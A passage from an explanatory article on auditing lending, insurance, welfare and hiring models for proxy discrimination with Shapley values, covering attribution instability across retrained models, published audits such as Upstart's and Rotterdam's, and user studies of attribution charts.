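In the second row, the price still involves a guess about D, but the guess makes prices more equal. PD is zero because the definition allows any mixture with a flat price. Lindholm and colleagues mention a stricter version that would detect this case, with no constant and weights that add up to exactly 1, but that version suits only prices meant to equal expected costs.

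Abootalebi and colleagues tried their method on two insurance datasets with gender as the sensitive attribute. In the first, on car insurance, women's expected claim costs were about 33% lower than those of otherwise identical men. Older policyholders were slightly less likely to be women, so guessing gender from age raised their prices a little. This proxy effect was much smaller than the direct effect of age. When the researchers reassigned gender so that it depended about ten times as strongly on age, the proxy effect grew about tenfold but was still smaller than the direct effect.

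The second dataset had 172,559 records and eleven inputs, all categorical. Categories have no slopes, so Abootalebi and colleagues changed one category at a time for 1,000 policyholders and split each price change into a direct part and a proxy part. They used Aumann–Shapley values, which extend Shapley values to continuous changes by moving from the old record to the new one in tiny steps. The median direct change was 9.6% of the average premium, and the median proxy change was 0.24%. The most influential category lowered expected claims directly but was more common among women, who had 7.7% more claims than comparable men, so its proxy effect offset part of the direct price reduction.

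A classifier could predict gender from the eleven inputs with an AUC of 0.62. Since the pricing model uses these inputs, an Equal Treatment Inspector would probably have an AUC well above 0.5, and with so many records the result would be highly statistically significant. The model would fail the test even though a typical proxy effect is only about 0.25% of the premium.

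## Checking whether the result survives correlation and retraining

Suppose an auditor traces most of the racial gap in a lender's model to postcode. The lender retrains the model, and the new version is just as accurate, but a second audit traces most of the gap to income. Both audits can be correct, because a model can rely on either of two collinear inputs, and small chance differences in training determine which one it uses.

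### Equal accuracy, different attributions

Here is an example with round numbers. Income and the postcode score each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. White applicants average one standard deviation higher than non-white applicants on both. Past interest rates were base − 0.5 × income − 0.5 × postcode, plus random noise with variance 1. Two models trained on these rates might look like this:

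| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | base − 0.2 × income − 0.8 × postcode | base − 0.8 × income − 0.2 × postcode |
| Mean squared error (best possible: 1) | 1.009 | 1.009 |
| Gap between groups | 1 point | 1 point |
| Postcode's share of the gap | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Income's share of the gap | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Moving 0.3 of the weight from one input to the other changes a prediction by 0.3 times the difference between the two inputs, which is small for almost everyone. This adds 0.3² × 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.009 to the mean squared error. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the same shift would add 0.18, and training would be much more likely to correct it.

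How a model ends up like C or D depends on the type of model. Least squares always gives the same weights on the same data. But with 200 loans, the difference between the two weights has a standard error of about 0.45, so a new sample of loans could easily produce either model. A lasso might drop one of the two inputs.

Gradient boosting, a popular method for lending data, builds decision trees one after another, and each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that this gives an advantage to whichever input the first tree uses. If the first tree uses postcode, further splits on postcode reduce the remaining errors slightly more than splits on income do, and the advantage builds up. They tested this with groups of five equally important inputs. Importance became more concentrated on one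 input as they added trees to a single model, but not when they averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees. Random forests train their trees independently, so they should spread importance more evenly.

Attributions can disagree even more between different types of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that agree on their outputs and finds that 35.4% of the pairs disagree substantially, meaning that the rank correlation between their attributions is below 0.5.

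### The Attribution Impossibility

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, the same three authors turn this problem into a theorem about rankings of inputs. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one input above another whenever that input has the larger attribution in the model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
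- It is complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order, with no ties. (This is unrelated to completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.)

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the procedure can produce both Model C and Model D. A complete ranking has to put either the postcode or income first. If it puts the postcode first, it must also do so for Model D, because the ranking is stable. But income has the larger attribution in Model D, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. If it puts income first, it is not faithful to Model C for the same reason. The proof was checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

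The theorem assumes that equally good models rank the inputs in opposite orders, which researchers call the Rashomon property. This must hold if the two inputs play exactly the same role in the data. Swapping the income and postcode columns in Model C then gives Model D, which is equally accurate. If the training procedure also treats all columns alike, each order should appear in half the models.

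The proof is simple, as the authors acknowledge, and the main practical question is whether its assumption holds for a particular dataset. Any two of the properties are compatible. An auditor can describe one model faithfully and completely, or give a stable ranking that leaves some inputs tied.

### When a proxy audit is a coin flip

The theorem applies to an audit that flags a proxy if it ranks above a correlated input that is not a proxy. It implies that an audit of a single trained model flags the proxy with probability close to 1/2, and that audits of two separately trained models give opposite results half the time. Both conclusions require the two inputs to be highly correlated and to have nearly equal true importance, meaning nearly equal average attributions over all the models that training could produce.

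How close to equal matters a great deal. Let Δ be the difference between the two inputs' average attributions, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one trained model to the next. If the differences are normally distributed, the less important input comes out on top with probability Φ(−Δ/σ):

| Δ/σ | Less important input ranks higher | Two audits disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
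| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% |

The corollary's formal condition is too loose to support its conclusion. For an audit of one model, it allows any Δ below σ times a critical value such as 1.96. Near that limit, the order would flip in only about 2.5% of models, so "coin flip" is accurate only if Δ is close to zero.

To see how correlation and importance interact, the authors trained models on simulated data with two correlated inputs and varied the difference between the inputs' true effects. A difference of 0.2, for example, means effects of 1.1 and 0.9. The table shows how often the ranking flipped:

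| Correlation | Difference 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 44% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

A second table in the same paper contradicts the row for 0.9. It also gives a flip rate of about 50% when the effects are equal and 48% when they differ by 0.1, but at a difference of 0.2 it gives 0%, where the first table gives 48%. In the first table, the ranking becomes stable only when the effects differ by almost a factor of two, whereas in the second, 1.1 against 0.9 is enough. An auditor should therefore measure the flip rate on her own data rather than take a threshold from either table.

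In the paper's lending example, a postcode and an income bracket have a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. The paper's simulations suggest that, in that range, a modest difference in importance is enough to make the ranking stable.

### How often rankings flip in real data

The study also surveyed 77 public datasets. It trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each, using different random seeds, and examined every pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5. A pair counted as unstable if the less common order of the two inputs appeared in more than 10% of the models. At least one pair was unstable in 52 of the datasets (68%). The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for larger ones.

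This shows that the problem is common, but a dataset counts if it has even one unstable pair, and that pair may not matter to an audit. A separate test of all pairs found that 10 of 91 were unstable in the Adult census data and 47 of 190 in the German credit data.

The paper calls 68% a conservative estimate, because 20 models often fail to reveal a pair that flips slightly more than 10% of the time. But the estimate could also be too high. By the paper's own calculation, a pair that really flips 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of looking unstable. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they were independent, there would be a 90% chance that at least one looked unstable and the dataset was counted.

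High correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In a Lending Club dataset of 32,581 loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, and no unstable pairs were found. Attributions for individuals can be less stable than averages. In a simulation with five correlated types of income, the top reason for rejection changed for 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants depending on which of 25 models was used.

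### One deployed model or a training procedure

The theorem is about the models that a training procedure could produce. A deployed model's weights are already fixed, so the only uncertainty in its attributions comes from sampling error.

According to the paper, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same type of model, trained on the same data with different seeds. Both could be right, because they would be examining different models. The postcode accounts for 0.8 points of the gap in Model C and 0.2 points in Model D.

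An audit also need not rank anything. Whether the model uses the postcode, how much of the gap the postcode carries and how large the gap is are all questions about sizes. Model C and Model D both use the postcode and both have a gap of 1 point, so these two findings survive the switch from one model to the other. The postcode's share does not. (With a lasso, even the finding that the model uses the postcode might not survive.)

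Which models the auditor should examine depends on the question:

| Question | What to examine |
|---|---|
| Did the model that rejected these applicants use their postcodes? | The version that rejected them |
| Does this month's version rely on postcodes as much as last month's? | Both versions |
| Does the lender's way of building models tend to make the postcode a proxy? | Many retrained models |
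| Would removing the postcode close the gap? | A model retrained without it |

The postcode carries 80% of the gap in Model C, but if the lender retrains without it, the gap is still 0.975 points. Subtracting the postcode's share from the original gap would give only 0.2 points. In the retrained model, least squares gives income a weight of −0.975, so income takes over almost everything that the postcode did.

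Retrained models can also differ in their decisions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes models that make different decisions about the same person from models that reach the same decision using different inputs. It also cautions that different attributions do not prove that the underlying mechanisms differ. The auditor should therefore recompute the gap for each version rather than assume that equally accurate models have equal gaps.

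### Why conditional values do not settle the order

Conditional Shapley values share credit between correlated inputs, so they might seem to solve the problem. They do make the two models look more alike. Treating the inputs as normally distributed, Rozenfeld's formula gives these shares of the 1-point gap:

| | Model C: postcode | Model C: income | Model D: postcode | Model D: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
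| Interventional | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Conditional | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The ranking of two inputs by conditional Shapley value still flips between equally accurate models if the inputs have equal effects on the outcome and the same position in the causal graph. Swapping them in any model also swaps their conditional values and leaves its accuracy unchanged, so the impossibility proof applies as before.

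A change from 0.52 to 0.48 hardly matters to an auditor who reports sizes. But for the same reason, conditional values would hide the real difference between Model C and Model D.

If the effects are unequal, conditional values may determine which feature ranks higher, but interventional values may do so too. *The Attribution Impossibility* concludes from experiments that both succeed or fail in the same cases. Those experiments compared two modes of the SHAP software, which the paper acknowledges is not a definitive test of conditional values. The theorem may not apply to income and postcode at all, because income affects where people can afford to live, so the two have different causal positions.

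### Averaging over retrained models

To study a training procedure, the auditor can retrain the model with different seeds and average the attributions. For each pair of inputs, she then tests whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero:

Z = |d| / (s / √M)

where M is the number of models, d is the average difference between the two inputs' attributions and s is its standard deviation across models. If Z is below 1.96, she reports the inputs as tied. For example, if the postcode's share exceeds income's by 0.05 points on average over 25 models, with a standard deviation of 0.4, then Z is 0.05 / 0.08 = 0.6, and the two are tied.

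The auditor should use the same people and the same background sample for every model, because differences in either can look like differences between models. In one test on breast cancer records, 162 pairs were unstable when the test records varied with the seed, but only 102 were unstable when the test records stayed fixed. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the training seed and the background sample separately. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than resampling the background on small datasets, such as one of 988 German credit records, but resampling caused more on two datasets with about 45,000 records each.

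*The Attribution Impossibility* recommends about 25 models. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. The number needed for a 5% flip rate is roughly 2.71 × (σ/Δ)², so it depends on how close the inputs are:

| Δ/σ | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.33 | 25 |
| 0.15 | about 120 |

The breast cancer data contain a pair of the last kind, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei. Their order still flipped 29.8% of the time with averages over 25 models. It never flipped with averages over 50, but the study trained only 50 models, so presumably every average used the same ones. If two inputs are exactly equal in importance, no number of models will settle their order, and the correct result is a tie.

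In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) show how averaging across models can mislead. They trained five neural networks on data in which two inputs had the same role. The inputs' averages across the networks were 4.65 and 3.90, which suggests a clear order where there is none. One input ranked higher in four of the networks, and the other ranked higher in the fifth, which was the second most accurate. They propose reporting an order only if it holds in every model that performs well. This is more cautious than averaging, and it leaves more pairs unranked.

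The main drawback is the training time. In tests by Caraker and colleagues, averaging 30 models with different seeds took 234 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for the usual approach of tuning 30 models and explaining the best one. That is practical for a small tree-based model but not for every system. The auditor also needs the training data and the lender's training code, so she can't do this with query access alone. Selecting models in a more elaborate way did not make the rankings more stable than changing the seed did.

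Averaging over seeds also doesn't remove variation that comes from the data, so a ranking that is stable across seeds could still change with next year's loans. Caraker and colleagues retrained models with seven seeds on each of seven simulated datasets. For single models, the seed and the dataset each accounted for about 40% of the variation in importance. After averaging, the seed accounted for 16% and the dataset for 74%.

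More importantly, the average does not describe the deployed model. Averaging Model C and Model D gives the postcode 0.5 points of the gap, which is wrong for both. An auditor of a deployed model should report that model's own attributions first, and add the range across retrained models if she also wants to draw conclusions about the training procedure. Alternatively, the lender could deploy the average of the retrained models. Because Shapley values are linear, the average of the signed attributions would then be correct for the deployed model.

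### Grouping correlated inputs

The auditor can instead add up the attributions of strongly correlated inputs, which takes less computation because it needs no retraining. Income and postcode together account for 1 point of the gap in both Model C and Model D, although the split between the two inputs differs. She can also treat the group as a single player when she computes the Shapley values, which may give a slightly different total if the inputs interact.

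The paper suggests examining inputs with a correlation above 0.5 as possible groups. This is a reasonable starting point, but inputs whose order is stable, such as age and credit history in the Lending Club data, should not be grouped, since combining them loses information.

Grouping income and postcode under a single total hides the distinction a discrimination audit is meant to draw, because income may be a legitimate reason to charge someone more, while the postcode may be a proxy for race. For a deployed model, the auditor should report the separate attributions as well as the total. If the question is about the training procedure, she may have to say that the data cannot separate the two inputs. She could then ask the lender to justify using the postcode, since dropping it in this example would raise the mean squared error by only about 2%.

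### Repeating the audit after each update

An audit of one version of a model is weak evidence of how the next version will divide its reliance between collinear inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports a simulation in which a model was retrained 50 times, with a little more noise added to the data each time. The rank correlation between the original ranking of inputs and the current one fell to 0.18 by the 31st round and was 0.42 at the end. Accumulating noise is a harsh test, but lenders' data do change from month to month.

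Fixing the random seed makes one result reproducible, but a small change in the data can still reverse the order of some pairs. Gradient boosting without random sampling of rows or columns produced identical rankings in all 50 runs on the same data. Training with a fixed seed on different random selections of 80% of the records left 45 pairs unstable, compared with 67 when only the seed changed.

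A lender could also train many versions and submit the one with the smallest attribution for the postcode, even though that version's gap could be just as large. The auditor should ask how many versions the lender trained and how it chose among them. Each time a new version goes into use, the auditor should measure both the gap and the postcode's share.

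## Audits on lending, public-sector and hiring data

Researchers have computed Shapley values for many models trained on records of real decisions, but they usually trained those models themselves. Published Shapley audits of systems in use appear to be rare. Most public audits of these systems compare outcomes between groups or change one input at a time.

### Lending models built by researchers

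In *Shapley values and fairness*, Giudici and Neelakantan studied 157,269 mortgage applications made in New York in 2017. All had met the initial requirements of the government-backed bodies that buy or insure mortgages, but lenders still rejected about 6%. About 8% of the applicants were Black and the rest were white. The summary statistics imply that lenders rejected Black applicants about 4 percentage points more often.

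Giudici and Neelakantan trained a logistic regression and a random forest to predict rejection from race, gender, income, loan amount and three other facts about the loan. They estimated interventional Shapley values by sampling. They then divided the applications at the median loan amount, trained new models on each half and computed the values again. The table shows race's share of all attributions, with its rank among the inputs:

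| Applications | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34% (1st of 7) | 3% (7th of 7) |
| Smaller loans | 13% (2nd of 6) | 1% (5th of 6) |
| Larger loans | 43% (1st of 6) | 91% (1st of 6) |

They describe the random forest as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Race seems unimportant for all loans together but dominates for larger ones. The logistic regression shows no such paradox, because race also ranks first for all loans together.

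But the three figures for the random forest come from three different forests. In a single model, race's overall share would be a weighted average of its shares for smaller and larger loans. A weighted average of 1% and 91% can be 3% only if the larger loans account for 2% or 3% of all attributions, which is unlikely, so the paradox probably comes from the retraining. An auditor could check whether one forest uses race differently for larger loans by splitting that forest's attributions by loan size.

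Race accounts for 91% of the attributions, not 91% of the declined loans as Giudici and Neelakantan write. That share doesn't show that race had a large effect, since the other inputs may have had hardly any. None of the inputs describes credit history or existing debts, so race may partly stand in for them.

The significance test is also weak. The rankings of inputs for smaller and larger loans were almost uncorrelated (−0.08 for the logistic regression and 0.02 for the random forest). With only six inputs, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the lack of a significant correlation is little evidence of whether the models differ.

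Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, asked whether a lender's other inputs reveal gender. They used the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan and trained their own models to predict default without gender as an input. They tested twelve configurations, which combined two types of model (logistic regression and gradient boosting), three ways of balancing defaults against repayments, and two sets of inputs (financial data with and without personal details such as age and marital status).

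They then trained models to predict gender from the same inputs. The AUC reached 0.65, and it was higher when the inputs included age and marital status. Among the financial inputs, the credit limit and the latest bill predicted gender best. An AUC of 0.65 is better than chance but far below the 0.93 that Ceccon and colleagues measured for gender in the Adult data.

The paper's accuracy figures of 0.76 to 0.78 are for predicting default, not gender. They are only slightly above the accuracy of about 0.75 that a model would get by predicting repayment for everyone, since about a quarter of the customers defaulted.

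The AUC for gender measures only proxy capacity. The evidence that the models use a proxy comes from the SHAP values of the models that predict default. In the configurations with only financial data, the credit limit accounted for 2% to 11% of the attributions, and the most recent repayment status for 13% to 29%. So the models use an input that carries some information about gender. But the credit limit may predict default equally well among men and among women, in which case it would be like lifting ability in the moving company example.

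Navya and colleagues also compared men's and women's attributions. The largest difference was for age, with a t-statistic of −6.98, followed by education (2.40) and marital status (−2.09). They conclude that the models assess men and women by different logic, but a logistic regression applies the same weights to everyone, and its average attribution for age will differ if the women in the data are younger than the men. With this many records, a t-statistic of 2 can mean a difference of only a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

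The predictions differed little between men and women. The ratio of the two groups' rates of favourable predictions was close to 1, and the other fairness measures were near their ideal values. Navya and colleagues take this as proof that standard tests miss hidden bias, but we would also expect these results if the proxies had little effect. In the insurance data, for example, the inputs revealed gender but the typical proxy effect was tiny. Measuring how much each input contributes to the gap in predicted default would help to settle the question.

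### A SHAP check at Upstart

One of the few published uses of Shapley values on a deployed model is a small check at Upstart, a US lending platform. The advocacy groups NAACP Legal Defense Fund and Student Borrower Protection Center had raised concerns that Upstart's use of data on applicants' education could disadvantage people of colour. In 2020, Upstart and the two groups appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) explains that Upstart supplied data and a list of inputs. The monitor worked on a replica of the core model, and the results were confirmed in Upstart's own environment.

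The monitor first measured how well all the inputs together predicted race (inferred using BISG), sex and age. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Attribute | Guessing from group sizes | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
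| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The monitor, Relman Colfax, concluded that the inputs predicted age well but did not predict race or sex substantially better than guessing. The conclusion about sex is debatable, since logistic regression improved the score by 0.10. Relman Colfax then trained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without the inputs that revealed age. Those inputs improved the predictions within at least one age group, so they were useful for more than revealing age.

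Upstart caps time-related inputs to limit what they reveal about age, but it could not cap one category of non-credit inputs. As a last step, it computed those inputs' SHAP values for 100,000 applicants and found that the means and medians were nearly identical for applicants under 62 and those aged 62 or over. Relman Colfax considered this unlikely if the inputs were acting solely as proxies for age.

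That is reasonable evidence against a proxy that consistently raises or lowers older applicants' scores. But equal means and medians can hide other differences between the groups. Also, the lender, not the monitor, did the calculation, and Relman Colfax does not specify whether the SHAP values were interventional or conditional. It also warns that inputs can combine inside the model to form a proxy that tests of individual inputs would miss.

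After seeing the preliminary results, Upstart put its policy on time-related inputs in writing, and the monitor recommended a stricter limit for the year of an applicant's most recent degree. The monitor's larger finding, from comparing outcomes, was that Upstart's model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. The monitor also found an alternative model that reduced the disparity. The alternative's measured accuracy was slightly worse, but within the range of uncertainty for the original. The monitor estimated that 3.7% more applicants would accept loans under the alternative, and that the lenders' and investors' expected profit would fall by about 3.6%.

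Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the company adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. The main exception was the standard for deciding whether a less discriminatory model is accurate enough, which the parties could not agree on.

### Audits that used other methods

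Auditors of other systems in use had very different kinds of access, which affected the methods they could choose:

| System | Who had access, and to what | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam's welfare fraud model | Journalists, to the model, code and training data | Comparing groups; changing attributes |
| Barcelona's public recruitment service | An outside auditor, to five years of records but not the software's matching rules | Ratios of selection rates |
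| Credit models of US card and car lenders | Federal examiners, to the lenders' models and practices | Comparing groups; searching for fairer models |
| Dutch checks on student grants | Researchers working with the agency, without data on ethnicity | Searching for groups with unusual outcomes |

An auditor could have computed Shapley values for the model Rotterdam used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The model consisted of 500 decision trees and had 315 inputs, including gender, age and language skills. Each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code through public records requests. The city refused to release the training data, but accidentally included it in the source code of some charts.

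The journalists ran the model on two copies of the records, one listing everyone as a man and the other listing everyone as a woman. Being recorded as a woman raised the average score by almost 0.02 and made a person 1.25 times as likely to exceed the threshold for investigation. The actual gap between women's and men's average scores was only 0.01, so other inputs must have offset about half the effect. Lighthouse Reports suggests that women may have had better Dutch skills. Splitting the gap with Shapley values could have tested this.

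Changing several related inputs together revealed a larger effect. About 20 inputs concerned language, and people whose Dutch was poor by every measure were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. Age had the strongest effect of any single characteristic, but only 52 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880.

Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after its own tests found bias that it could not remove. The city later agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether explanation methods could have made the system safer. It concludes that they could have addressed only a small part of the hazards, since several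 major ones would have remained even if people could read the model directly. For example, the city had collected its training data partly by investigating groups that officials had chosen.

Amsterdam used an interpretable model for its welfare applications. None of its 15 inputs named gender or race, but Lighthouse Reports notes that the designers knew some could still be proxies for them. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes how Sweden's social insurance agency refused to disclose the code or inputs of its fraud model. Outsiders therefore could not have computed attributions for it.

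An audit is possible even without data on ethnicity. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, used data on more than 250,000 students to study risk scores that the Dutch education agency had assigned between 2012 and 2023. Their software searched for groups with unusual outcomes without using data on anyone's background. It pointed to disparities, already known from other work, that affected students with a non-European migration background.

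In recruitment, disparities can arise outside the model. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the service that Barcelona's development agency runs for employers. Staff choose search terms, TalentClue, a commercial platform, returns candidates, and staff then shortlist from the results. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. Men and women had similar outcomes overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women were shortlisted at only 79% of the rate for men. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted at 30% of the rate for men, though the data included only 285 non-binary candidates. No candidates aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although this age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

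The records did not include candidates' skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not check whether these explained the differences. Shapley values for TalentClue's ranking would have covered only one stage of the process, not the effects of the staff's search terms and choices. The overall gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, several years before the audit appeared.

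Government examiners can demand more from a company than journalists can. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports on examinations of unnamed credit card and car lenders. At the card lenders, examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. For most of the models they reviewed, they also found alternatives that appeared to reduce the disparities with similar accuracy. They told the lenders to search for such alternatives themselves, and the lenders have begun setting up ways to do so. Some of the car lenders' models had over a thousand inputs, which the lenders did not adequately check for proxies before using the models. They also had not verified that their methods for selecting the reasons given to rejected applicants were accurate, a check that would also apply to reasons chosen with SHAP.

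Public audits of clinical risk scores are harder to find. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. By 2021 the system had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. The audit found gaps in data protection and in how the system's outputs fitted into hospital decisions. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in the past decade.

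### Language models that read CVs

When the input is text, such as a CV, the players are usually tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model splits the text into. A coalition is a version of the CV with some tokens visible and the rest masked.

When a CV reveals gender in several places, Shapley values divide the effect of gender among them, which makes it harder to detect. Suppose a screening model deducts 10 points whenever it can tell that an applicant is a woman, and her CV contains five clues, such as her first name and the name of a women's football club. Any one clue is enough, so masking a single clue doesn't change the score. Each clue has a Shapley value of −2, because it is the first of the five to be added in a fifth of the possible orders. With 20 clues, each would have a value of only −0.5, which is easy to overlook among hundreds of tokens. The auditor can avoid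 this by treating all the clues as one player, which then receives the full −10.

Grouping also makes the calculation manageable. A CV with 500 tokens has far too many coalitions to test, but one divided into ten parts has only 1,024. The auditor must then decide what to put in place of the missing text. Masking a woman's name compares it with no name, so an auditor who wants to compare it with a man's name has to insert one.

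*Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019), an early study that used phrases as the players in the Shapley calculation, examined how a language model chooses between "he" and "she". In sentences about two women, the model chose "he" only 1.2% of the time. Yet the part of its output not attributed to either woman favoured "he" in every sentence, so the model had a male default, which the words for the two women usually reversed.

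Studies of application documents have used token attributions mainly to find words that reveal gender. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021), researchers masked tokens such as "baseball", measured how much their own classifier's predictions changed, and combined the results across CVs. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) also computes SHAP values for tokens. It associates nouns such as "research", "student" and "surgery" more with letters about women, though a selection committee would have good reason to read these words. Neither study examined an employer's system in use. To learn whether a hiring model penalises such words, an auditor would also need their attributions in that model's score.

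For language models that score candidates, researchers often swap names instead. *FAIRE* (2025) tested several commercial models, outside any employer's hiring process, by giving the same CVs male and female names. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the average score for human resources jobs was 4.14 with male names and 4.22 with female names. For information technology jobs, it was 4.26 with male names and 4.18 with female names. Of the ten occupations with published figures, five had higher scores for female names, three had higher scores for male names and two had no difference. No difference was larger than 0.10. The scores for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini are identical in all 20 cases with swapped names, which suggests a copying error, so these figures need checking. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) uses a similar design, with matched CVs containing different identity cues.

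Swapping the names on CVs shows whether the name affects the score. But if the rest of the CV still reveals the applicant's gender, the model may respond to that instead, and the test will understate the effect of gender. The auditor can change all the gender clues together to measure their total effect, then use Shapley values to divide that effect between the name and the rest of the CV.

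## Presenting the result to people who must judge it

The people who act on an audit, such as a lender's managers or a regulator, may see only a chart of the attributions. A common type ranks the inputs by mean absolute attribution. For Model B, the lender's model without race, that chart would show the middle column of this table:

| Input | Mean absolute attribution | Share of the gap between races |
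|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.80 | 0 |
| Postcode | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Race | no bar | 0 |

A reader would correctly conclude from the chart that the lender looks mainly at salary, somewhat at postcode and never at race, but could not tell that non-white applicants pay 0.72 points more. Researchers have run experiments to test whether people notice unfairness in cases like this.

### Charts that show gender and charts that show a proxy

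Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people in the United States to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. They recruited 369 people online and kept the answers of 350. The loans were real and came from the website Prosper, but the researchers invented each applicant's gender so that women repaid late more often than men. Some participants worked with a logistic regression that used gender. Others worked with one that instead used the applicant's university, a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

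Each participant saw ten applicants with the model's predictions and then made their own. The model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time, a ratio of 0.67. A bar chart also showed 206 participants how much each input had contributed. The bars came from the regression's weights, so they were similar but not identical to interventional Shapley values.

Before showing participants a second set of ten applicants, the researchers told them all that the model accepted women at less than 80% of the rate for men. About half of the participants in the university version also saw how strongly each university was associated with women or men. The other half got only a general warning about proxies, with postcode as a proxy for race as the example.

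The table shows the effects on two measures. The rating is how strongly participants agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the model was fair across genders. The ratio is women's acceptance rate divided by men's in the participants' own decisions. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Change | Gender version: rating | Gender version: ratio | University version: rating | University version: ratio |
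|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the chart | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Disclosing the gap, no chart | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Disclosing the gap, with chart | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Disclosing the gap and the universities' link to gender, no chart | – | – | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Disclosing both, with chart | – | – | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Chart and all disclosures, compared with neither | −1.01* | +0.01 | −0.46* | +0.03 |

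Participants rated the model almost a full point less fair when the chart included gender, but their ratings barely changed when it included university, although the model was just as biased. The main danger in presenting an audit of a model like Model B is that readers look for the sensitive attribute and are reassured when they don't find it.

The chart also made people's decisions less equal in both versions. Their acceptance rate for women fell by 13 percentage points in the gender version and 7 in the university version, while their rate for men did not change significantly. Some participants seem to have read the bars as facts about the applicants. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

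Explaining the link between university and gender helped participants to recognise the unfairness, with or without the chart. It changed their decisions significantly only if they also had the chart, perhaps because they could see from the chart which predictions to doubt. Even then, the disclosures mostly just undid the harm that the chart had caused, since participants with the chart and all the disclosures treated women and men about as equally as participants with neither. A few were unmoved by the disclosures, including one who commented that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

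The evidence on disclosure is weaker than the evidence on the chart. Goyal and colleagues measured the effect of disclosure by comparing the same people's first and second sets of decisions, and no group made the second set without a disclosure. Everyone had also just answered a question about whether the model was fair across genders, which could have changed their decisions by itself. The participants were members of the public who judged one applicant at a time, whereas a regulator reads figures for thousands.

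Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 study of rental housing by Wang, Liang and Yin that found similar harm. Explanations of a biased model made people's decisions less fair, even after they could no longer see the predictions and explanations.

### The same recommendations with different words highlighted

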